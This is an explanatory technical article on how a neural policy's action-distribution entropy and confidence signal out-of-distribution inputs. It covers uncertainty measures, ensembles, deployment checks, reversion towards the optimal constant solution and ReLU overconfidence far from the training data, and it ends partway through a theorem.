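# How a neural policy's output uncertainty signals extrapolation to unfamiliar inputs

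## Action distributions, unfamiliar inputs and measures of uncertainty

A neural policy is a neural network that maps an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, to a choice of action. Neural policies control robots and game-playing programs, and a language model is also one, with the next word as its action. Many policies first compute a probability for every available action, and the system then takes the most probable action or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probabilities often even out on observations far from the training data, so a policy that gives one action nearly all the probability in a familiar scene may spread it over several in an unfamiliar one. Because the policy already computes these probabilities for every decision, developers use their spread as a warning that the input is unfamiliar and the system should stop, ask for help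 or hand over control. The warning is imperfect because probability can also spread for other reasons, and on some unfamiliar inputs it stays concentrated on a single action.

### From observation to action

Take a drone that follows forest trails and has four actions: turn left, turn right, fly straight on, hover. The camera image passes through the layers of the network, and the last layer produces one raw score for each action. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

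pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of action i, and the sum runs over all the actions. The outputs are positive and add up to 1. Logits of (4.57, 0, 0, 0) become probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), while logits of (0.24, 0.17, 0.09, 0) become (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22). Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all four doesn't change the probabilities. The exponential makes softmax steep, so a gap of 2 makes one action about seven times as probable as another. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of neural networks' overconfident predictions to this steepness.

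The resulting set of probabilities is the action distribution, written p(a|s) for action a and observation s. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a bell curve usually replaces softmax. In teaching slides from MIT on policy optimisation, the network sets the curve's mean and variance.

A trained policy's action distribution depends on the training method. In imitation learning, developers record demonstrators' actions and adjust the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(a|s), on each recorded action. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that this loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. An imitator that fits its data well therefore reproduces how often the demonstrators chose each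 action, including any inconsistency in their choices.

Reinforcement learning has no demonstrator, and, as slides from Georgia Tech on deep reinforcement learning note, there are no correct action labels to train against. Instead, the network tries actions and receives a reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to reward. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) hypothesize in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that if the best behaviour is mostly non-random, training must concentrate the action distribution in situations the agent meets. Nothing in training forces the distribution to concentrate in situations the agent never meets, so it may stay spread out there.

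### Measuring how flat a distribution is

The simplest measure is the maximum probability, maxᵢ pᵢ, where a low value signals uncertainty. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely, so the maximum for the drone's four actions is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) also compute the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely options, which is small when the second is almost as likely as the first.

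| Action distribution | Maximum probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.38 |

The measures can rank distributions differently. The last row is the most uncertain by entropy and maximum probability, but the even split between two actions is the most uncertain by margin. The choice between entropy and maximum probability seems to matter less. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and its detection scores closely tracked those of maximum probability.

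### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input resembles the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not. A network returns an answer for both, but no training example constrained its answer to an OOD input, so the network is extrapolating.

Researchers decide by convention how much an input must differ from the training data to count as OOD. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) finds no agreed definition and separates two ideas that the term often covers. Distributional shift is a difference between whole populations of data, as when a drone's vision network is trained on daytime images and the drone then flies at night. A particular network's domain of competence is the set of inputs on which its individual predictions deserve confidence. A network can fail on a rare input from the same source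 as its training data, and it can perform well on inputs from a new source. Competence is what matters for a deployed system, but most experiments label inputs by their source because that is easy to establish.

Unlike image classifiers, policies can face anomalies in how the world responds to their actions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these anomalies, such as altered gravity, from anomalies in what the agent observes, such as a smudge on a camera lens. A policy that receives only the current observation cannot detect altered gravity until it leads to an unusual observation. Some faults never do. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on a simulated moon lander and, in one condition, replaced its sensor readings with readings from up to ten time steps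 earlier. Each delayed reading was normal on its own. The best of the eight detectors scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with more than 0.99 for random sensor noise.

### Why a distribution can be flat

Suppose the trail forks and both branches lead to the same clearing. In the training data, half the pilots went left and half went right. The cross-entropy loss is lowest at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where it averages 0.69 nats; a network that gave left 0.97 and right 0.03 would average 1.77. The even split is therefore the correct output, learned from plenty of examples. Its entropy is four times that of the confident distribution in the table and its maximum probability is only 0.5, but neither value indicates whether the fork is unfamiliar.

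Training can also reward randomness directly. Sedlmeier and colleagues describe the entropy bonus that developers often add to the objective in proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to keep the agent exploring and prevent overconfidence. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also trains the agent to seek out states where its entropy is high. Imitation learning can reward entropy too. *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a real trail-following drone whose first network gave its preferred direction a probability of 0.9 to 0.99. The drone favoured flying straight so strongly that it turned too late. Its developers added an entropy reward and label smoothing, which replaces training targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, and the less confident network flew better. Such training raises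 entropy on familiar trails, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones by monitoring entropy.

The remaining cause is unfamiliar input, which a deployment check is meant to detect. Away from the training data, the features that normally push one logit far above the others may be weak or absent. The logits then lie closer together, and softmax returns a flat distribution. On one account, such outputs settle at the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises training loss for a network that has to ignore its input.

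### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The fork and the unfamiliar scene illustrate the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity or chance in the situation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain it by asking whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50% in both cases, but they could look up the word, whereas they have no way to find out the coin's result before the toss. *JUCAL* (2026) states a condition that applies to the fork: anyone who knew the true distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible.

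Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on how the problem is defined. The ambiguity at the fork is irreducible given the drone's current inputs, but it disappears if the drone also receives its destination as an input and the branches lead to different places.

The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can decline to act, wait or gather information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point in reply to an argument they credit to Bayesian statisticians, that the source may not matter to a system that must act at once. A drone gains nothing by calling a person to a fork where either branch will do, but the same call may save it in front of a burnt forest, which it has never seen before. One action distribution cannot separate these cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that a single network trained in the usual way yields probabilities but no information about how far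 to trust them, so it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. On that view, any rise in its entropy on unfamiliar inputs is a useful side effect that training does not guarantee.

An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, is meant to supply the missing estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the full training set, and they average the networks' probabilities. Training on the same examples makes the networks agree on inputs near the training data, but their different starting weights can leave them disagreeing on inputs far from it. In the usual calculation, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged distribution, the aleatoric part is the average of the networks' own entropies, and the epistemic part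 is the difference between the two.

Suppose four networks each output (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) at the fork. The average and each member have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the epistemic part is zero. If, on a strange image, two networks instead assign all their probability to left and the other two assign all of theirs to right, the average is still (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but each member has zero entropy, so all 0.69 nats are epistemic. The averaged distribution alone cannot distinguish these two cases. However, if all four networks output the same flat distribution on the strange image, they do not disagree, and the formula classifies their uncertainty as aleatoric.

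*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to agents, on the principle that epistemic uncertainty about actions falls for situations seen in training and stays higher elsewhere. In practice, ensembles detect unfamiliar situations moderately well. In moon-lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, disagreement among networks that predicted the lander's next state scored 0.72 on average across nine kinds of fault. The best detector, which measured how far the lander's actual next state was from the predicted one, scored 0.87.

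The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, each certain of a different answer, much like the split ensemble above. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if defined by how many models remain possible. Under a third definition, it depends on how much training data was nearby. Kirchhof and colleagues also report experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones. These results fit the theory poorly, but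 they are encouraging for anyone who has only a single network's entropy to work with.

### The parts of a deployment check

A deployment check runs alongside the policy and computes a number, called the signal, for each observation. Entropy is one example. If the signal crosses a threshold, the check triggers a fallback.

Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs a policy will meet, so they usually set the detection threshold from familiar data. For most of the detectors they tested, Mittag and colleagues used a high percentile of the scores on normal runs. Conformal prediction, a stricter method, uses held-out data to pick a threshold that bounds the error rate, provided that new data resemble the held-out data. A check can also accumulate evidence over time. Nasvytis and colleagues argue for this because a dirty lens produces a long run of slightly wrong images, perhaps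 none of them wrong enough to raise an alarm by itself.

The fallback may be a request for help, a switch to a simpler controller or, in an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, parking a self-driving car at the roadside. It needs to be designed as carefully as the signal that triggers it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a drone that simply lands when its perception fails may come down in trees or on a road. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), the alarm instead triggers a choice among several strategies, such as finding an empty flat roof.

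At a given threshold, a check's detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. Suppose three OOD images produce entropies of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4, and three in-distribution images produce 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three OOD images and one in-distribution image. Lowering it to 0.35 flags all three OOD images at the same false-alarm rate.

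AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the OOD image has the higher entropy in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

A check with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is poorly suited to cases where one kind of input is much rarer than the other. For example, if 100 of 100,000 observations are OOD, a check with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will catch 95 of them but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine.

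AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be badly overconfident and still give a usable signal. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its maximum probability averaged 91%. A rule that stopped the system when this probability fell below 50% would have let most of the noise through. Yet the AUROC was 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits.

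## Image classifiers that drift towards the average answer on shifted inputs

Image classifiers are a simple setting for studying why action distributions flatten. A classifier's only action is to name a class, and researchers can move its inputs away from the training data in measured steps, for example by rotating images or adding noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD images than on familiar ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output drifts towards the single answer that would have done best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. On this account, the drift produces a flat distribution only when that average answer is itself flat.

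### Maximum probability as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's maximum probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of scenes from another dataset. The maximum probability separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUROC was 0.91. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it was 0.96 when the unfamiliar inputs were other handwritten characters, but only 0.85 when they were printed characters.

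The method also worked on text when the shift was large. With a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, it scored 0.95 at distinguishing film reviews from product reviews. With a network that labelled parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, it scored 0.80 at distinguishing the articles from tweets, but only 0.61 at distinguishing them from blog posts, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

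*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" and says their baseline, maximum probability, was still hard to beat five years later. Later detectors have outperformed it. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 classifiers trained for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images, maximum probability caught 47% of OOD images on average, and Müller and Hein's detector caught 65%.

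The probabilities fell much less than one might expect from these detection scores. On photographs of scenes, the CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 0.72 and the CIFAR-100 network gave 0.56, whereas evenly spread probabilities would be 0.10 and 0.01. Confidence also did not fall steadily with distance from the training data. The CIFAR-100 network gave its top class 0.77 on pure random noise, which looks less like a photograph than any scene does. An explanation of flattening therefore has to allow for outputs that move only part of the way towards an even spread, and that sometimes move less on stranger inputs.

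### The best answer without an input

The end point of the drift is the optimal constant solution (OCS), the output f with the lowest average loss over the N training labels yᵢ:

f* = argmin (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

The OCS depends on the loss function L. For cross-entropy, let qₖ be the share of training examples with label k, and let the network output the same probabilities p for every input. The average loss is −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ, which splits into two parts:

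−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = H(q) + D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

The first part is the entropy of the training labels, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when p equals q. The best constant output therefore gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 10% of the training images show cats, a classifier that cannot use its input should give cats a probability of 0.10.

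With squared error, the network outputs a number f, and the loss for a label y is (y − f)². Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the mean of the training labels.

The Gaussian loss applies to networks that output a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The loss for one example is ln v + (y − μ)²/v. If the training labels have mean m and variance S, the average loss is

ln v + (S + (m − μ)²)/v

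This is lowest at μ = m, and setting the derivative with respect to v to zero then gives v = S. Kang and colleagues call this last quantity the standard deviation in their appendix, but it is the variance. Suppose a network learns to estimate age from four photographs of people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70. The mean is 40 and the variance is 350, so the OCS is an age of 40 with a standard deviation of about 19 years. The network might estimate 30, give or take 4, for a clear photograph of a young adult. After full reversion, it would output 40, give or take 19, for everyone.

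Kang and colleagues hypothesize that outputs on high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend to move towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the inputs become less likely under the training distribution. The loss determines whether this drift is visible as uncertainty. Networks trained with cross-entropy usually produce a flatter distribution, and networks that output a Gaussian usually produce a wider curve. A network trained with squared error outputs only a number, so a steering network of this kind would drift towards the average steering angle without any sign of uncertainty.

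### How the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers φ, the features that the previous layer computed. It multiplies them by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed list of biases b and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Only Wφ depends on the input, so the biases determine more of the result when Wφ shrinks.

Kang and colleagues attribute the shrinking to a mismatch between the directions of the shifted features and the directions the weights respond to. Training features tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible features, and the weights come to respond mainly to that part. Features that point elsewhere have little effect on the next layer, however large they are. Suppose a layer has three feature directions, responds only to the first two and passes those on at their original size. The features (3,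 4, 0) have length 5 and pass through unchanged. The features (3, 0, 4) also have length 5, but the layer reduces them to (3, 0, 0), which has 60% of that length. If two further layers each keep 60% of the length, 22% of the original remains.

The biases do not depend on the input, so they contribute in full at every layer. If the features at some late layer shrank to zero, the output would depend only on the weights and biases of the remaining layers. Kang and colleagues call this the accumulation of model constants. The output can drift to the optimal constant solution (OCS) only if these constants produce approximately the OCS.

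They checked each step on a small network for handwritten digits, using rotated digits as OOD inputs, and on a larger network for CIFAR-10, using noisy images. In the later layers, the size of Wφ fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the effect grew stronger with depth. A smaller share of the features also lay within the directions the weights respond to. When they set the late features to zero, the output closely matched the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error. The same trends appeared in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network.

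A simplified last layer shows the effect on probabilities. Let the logits be b + s(4, 0, 0, 0), where s is the share of the input's signal that survives and b holds the biases. With b = 0, a familiar input (s = 1) gives the first class a probability of 0.95. At s = 0.25, close to the 22% in the example above, the probability is 0.48. At s = 0, all four classes have a probability of 0.25. The first class remains the most probable until the signal vanishes, but its margin over the other classes shrinks steadily as s falls.

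### Unequal training labels

The limit in that example is uniform because b = 0, which matches training data with equal numbers of each class. Policies rarely train on such balanced data. A drone that follows forest trails mostly flies straight, so suppose 70% of its training actions are "straight" and 10% each are "left", "right" and "hover". The biases that reproduce these shares are ln 0.7 for "straight" and ln 0.1 for each of the others. The table shows the policy's output for an image of a left-hand bend, which adds 4s to the logit for "left".

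| Surviving signal s | Left | Right | Straight | Hover | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from training shares (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0 |

Entropy rises at first and then falls, ending at 0.94 nats against a maximum of 1.39. The output therefore looks less uncertain for an image with no signal left than for one with a quarter of its signal. The most probable action also changes from left to straight, so a drone that always takes the most probable action would fly straight on instead of turning at the bend. An alarm that fires when the maximum probability drops below 0.5 would not fire in any of the three rows.

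Because entropy can move in either direction, a researcher who measured only the distance from a uniform distribution could miss or misread the drift. The divergence from the training shares is a better test of the hypothesis because it falls to zero as the output reaches the average answer. It may not be a better warning of unfamiliar inputs, because it can also be low when the network has good reason to choose a frequent action. On a familiar straight stretch of trail, for example, adding the same signal of 4 to the logit for "straight" gives that action a probability of 0.99, yet the output is only 0.32 nats from the training shares.

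### The evidence for reversion

In one demonstration, Kang and colleagues rotated images of the digit 6 by increasing angles and plotted the network's average output, which moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS). Such plots can be misleading because confident guesses of different digits also average out to a flat distribution. Their main experiments avoid this problem by measuring each input's distance to the OCS before averaging.

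Kang and colleagues used eight datasets and trained each model five times. They tested image classifiers on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes, and, after training on product pictures, on household objects in photographs, clip art and paintings. Two more datasets kept the classes but changed the subclasses. They tested a text classifier on Amazon reviews by new users. For the Gaussian loss, they tested one network on skin images from patients in other countries and another on estimating age from blurred faces.

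To measure the shifts on a common scale, they trained a small separate classifier to tell each evaluation set from the training set. The OOD score is this classifier's average confidence that the evaluation inputs came from the evaluation set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across the three losses and the different kinds of network, outputs were closer to the OCS on datasets with higher OOD scores.

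The Gaussian results are the most informative part of this evidence. Kang and colleagues observed that a Gaussian network outputs a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs, as reversion to the OCS predicts. If networks simply produced smaller numbers on such inputs, the variance would shrink. Smaller outputs could also explain the cross-entropy results, because small logits always give flat probabilities, so those results alone can't rule out this explanation.

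The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD reviews that the network misclassified, to amplify the shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown that networks tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, even familiar ones, so some of the drift on this dataset may reflect error alone.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both their measurements have limits. The OOD score can be high for inputs that the network handles well. For example, if the evaluation set consisted of all the snowy pictures from the training set, a classifier could easily recognise it, even though the network had trained on every picture in it. The distance to the OCS is comparable between datasets only when they contain similar proportions of each label, as the bend and the straight trail illustrate.

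Each result also describes a whole dataset, but a deployment check has to work on one observation at a time. Average outputs can move clearly towards the OCS while many individual outputs stay confident.

### The mathematical argument and its assumptions

Kang and colleagues support the mechanism with proofs about a simpler network, a stack of ReLU layers without biases that separates two classes. They assume the network is trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, until the training loss reaches zero. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such training moves towards small weights that still classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin.

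Kang and colleagues show that if a smaller network could already fit the data, the weight matrices of a deeper and wider one are close to rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. Features of training inputs must keep a substantial size at every layer for the output to reach the margin. OOD features with only a small component along the next layer's direction lose most of their size there, and later layers cannot restore it.

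The theorem applies only to features with little component along the favoured direction. The measurements on digits and photographs support the idea that OOD features are usually like this, but it remains a hypothesis. The published bound is also looser than the explanation suggests. It is proportional to ε + C^(−1/L)·√((L+1)/L), where ε is the size of the component along the favoured direction, C is a constant and L is the number of layers. The second term approaches 1 as layers are added, so the bound does not fall to zero even when ε does. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter term that does vanish with depth.

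A separate result shows that, for a network with one bias added to its output, gradient flow makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin. If these borderline examples have the same mix of classes as the full training set, the bias approximates the OCS. The proof does not establish that they do, and a rare class could supply most of the borderline examples, which would make the default answer lean towards that class.

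All of this applies only to inputs within a fixed distance of the origin. A separate proof shows that ReLU networks can become extremely confident as an input moves arbitrarily far from the origin.

### Inputs that make the features grow

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which reversion fails. In the first, they altered images of digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the network's loss. The altered images had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, yet their outputs were farther from the OCS and their features were larger throughout the network. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns features more closely with the weights, whereas rotating a digit aligns them less closely.

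The second case involves no attacker. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, the network that estimated age reverted towards the OCS, but it moved away from the OCS when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across an image. Feature sizes shrank with blur and grew with impulse noise. The network also estimated higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture, which the noise added, as a sign of wrinkles.

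Both cases contradict the hypothesis as a general rule but support the proposed mechanism, since the output moved away from the average answer exactly where the features grew. This is a problem for deployed systems because a strange input can contain a strong version of a feature the network relies on. A camera with faulty pixels might produce such inputs, and a check on output uncertainty might not flag them.

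### Tests and disputes from 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein examined pretrained ImageNet models and found that OOD images can produce larger features than familiar ones. They conclude that the pattern of smaller features for OOD inputs "does not hold generally". In their view, another group's earlier report of this pattern relied mostly on simple networks and strong over-training. But they also found that very plain images, such as a single block of colour, often produce small features.

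Their own detector discards feature size by rescaling every feature vector to length one. It then measures how far the vector lies from the nearest class average, accounting for how widely the features normally spread. Rescaling reduced the average share of OOD images the method missed from 42.5% to 34.9%.

This evidence does not directly refute the mechanism, because Müller and Hein measured the features that enter the last layer, while Kang and colleagues measured the product of those features and the weights. Large features can still give a small product if they are poorly aligned with the weights, as (3, 0, 4) was in the three-direction example. The two groups also studied different shifts. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the appearance of familiar classes, whereas Müller and Hein used images from outside the ImageNet classes.

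Even so, their results show that a detector relying on this drift can miss many unfamiliar images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, maximum probability detected only 28% of the OOD images on a standard ResNet-50, the architecture that Kang and colleagues used for ImageNet, and 73% on the most accurate of the 44 models.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse how infinitely wide networks that output a number and are trained with squared error behave far from their training data. They prove that, for a broad class of these networks without layer normalisation (which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread), some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also prove that one normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. In small experiments with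 a single input variable, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of normalised networks levelled off.

A network with bounded output does not necessarily give the average answer on shifted inputs. When Ziomek and colleagues tested age estimation on faces from ethnic groups absent from the training set, their best normalised network reached an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.68 on familiar groups. R² is the share of the variation in the true ages that the estimates account for. A network that gave every face the same age could not score above zero, so this one was still using the images.

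Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why reversion might depend on high-dimensional inputs. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs lie almost at right angles, and the dangerous training sets in their proof become very unlikely. The function that relates a new input to the training inputs is also nearly constant over a large region, much of it outside the training data, so the output is nearly constant there too. Results from curves with one input variable, where networks extrapolate in straight lines, may therefore be a poor guide to how networks behave on camera images.

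*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a trained network's output as its initial output plus corrections from all the training steps, each weighted by how similarly the network's parameters affect the new input and the training inputs. OOD inputs fall outside the directions that training has covered, so they receive "weak or ambiguous corrections". The paper does not test the OCS, but its formula is consistent with Kang and colleagues' account of the biases. Changing a last-layer bias affects every input equally, so these corrections would still apply in full to an unfamiliar image while the others weakened.

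Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, defend the more pessimistic view that networks fit approximations whose errors grow outside the training data. They tested this on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could settle 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone, while ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries. Reverting to the OCS avoids runaway outputs, but a plausible constant is harder to notice than an output that visibly diverges. An estimated age of 400 is obviously wrong, whereas an estimate of 40 for an unreadable photograph looks like any other answer. This danger is greatest for networks that output only a single number, since a wide Gaussian or a flat distribution at least indicates uncertainty.

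### Making abstention the default answer

If a network drifts towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), a developer can choose the loss so that the OCS is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tried this in a task where the system either names an image's class or abstains. The reward is +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the system is correct with probability p, naming a class has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so the system should name one only when p is above 0.8.

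The first system predicts the expected reward of choosing each class and of abstaining for each image, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Training uses squared error, so the OCS for each action is its average reward over the training data. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so any given class is correct one time in ten and choosing it has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so a system that has reverted completely to the OCS abstains.

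A partial drift towards the average answer can be enough to make the classifier abstain. Suppose the predicted reward of the correct class is −3.5 + 4.5s, where s is the share of the input's signal that remains, so it falls from +1 towards −3.5 as the signal is lost. Once s drops below 0.78, a loss of about 22% of the signal, this reward is negative and abstaining has the highest predicted reward.

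The second system is an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. No training image is labelled "abstain", so abstaining has zero probability in the OCS. As the input becomes less familiar, the probabilities of the ten classes even out, but the system still picks the most probable one. If it ends up guessing at random, its average reward is −3.5 per image.

Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with the classifier on four of the image datasets. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and the classifier almost never did, so the gap in reward widened. The researchers also built an oracle, a classifier with the best possible threshold for abstaining and with probabilities adjusted using the shifted images. The reward predictor's performance was much closer to the oracle's than to the ordinary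 classifier's.

Most developers would first try an ordinary classifier with a threshold on its maximum probability, set from familiar images, but the comparison omits this option. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of loss changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but does not show whether reward prediction beats a simple deployment check. Kang and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they say that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

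Whether the default action is cautious also depends on the training data. An action that is correct in a share q of the training examples has an average reward of 5q − 4, which is positive when q exceeds 0.8. If flying straight were correct in 70% of a drone's training examples, it would average −0.5, and a drone with no useful signal would choose a safe hover, which has a reward of 0. If flying straight were correct in 90% of them, it would average +0.5, and the drone would fly straight into the unfamiliar scene. Developers who rely on reversion have to compute the OCS for their own data to know the default action.

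### From classifiers to policies

Kang and colleagues left sequential decision problems to future work, along with imitation learning, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods. Imitation learning with a cross-entropy loss is the closest to what they tested, because its training labels are fixed. Its OCS gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in the demonstrations, as in the example of the drone at the bend.

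This extends less directly to reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a network learns to predict the future reward of each action, but the training targets include the network's own earlier predictions, so their average changes during training and the network has no fixed average to revert to. Policy-gradient methods have no labels. The natural equivalent of the OCS is the policy that earns the most reward while ignoring its observations, which in many tasks could be to take the same action every time. If so, an agent that fully reverted to this policy would become more certain on unfamiliar inputs, and its entropy would fall, whereas a deployment check relies on entropy rising.

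## The proof that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if almost any input is scaled up far enough, a ReLU classifier gives nearly all its probability to one class. The drift towards the average answer therefore doesn't continue however far an input moves from the training data, so output uncertainty isn't a dependable warning. The proof concerns inputs that can be much larger than any valid image, so it can hold for the same network that becomes less confident on blurred or rotated pictures. The result is most relevant to policies that read sensor values with no fixed upper limit.

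### Why a ReLU network is made of flat pieces

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on and passes its value through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed biases, so each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Switching a unit changes this function, so the input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and the network computes one affine function in each. Convolutions, average pooling and residual connections are linear, and max pooling only selects one of its inputs, so common image networks also have this structure.

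There are finitely many of these regions, because N units have at most 2^N on–off patterns. Each region is also convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves αx along a straight line away from the origin. Once αx leaves a region it cannot return, because the region would then have to contain all the points in between. Since there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves.

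### The theorem and its proof

In region l, the logits are f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where the matrix Vˡ has one row of weights for each class and aˡ holds the constants. Theorem 3.1 requires that no Vˡ contain two identical rows. Then, for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε

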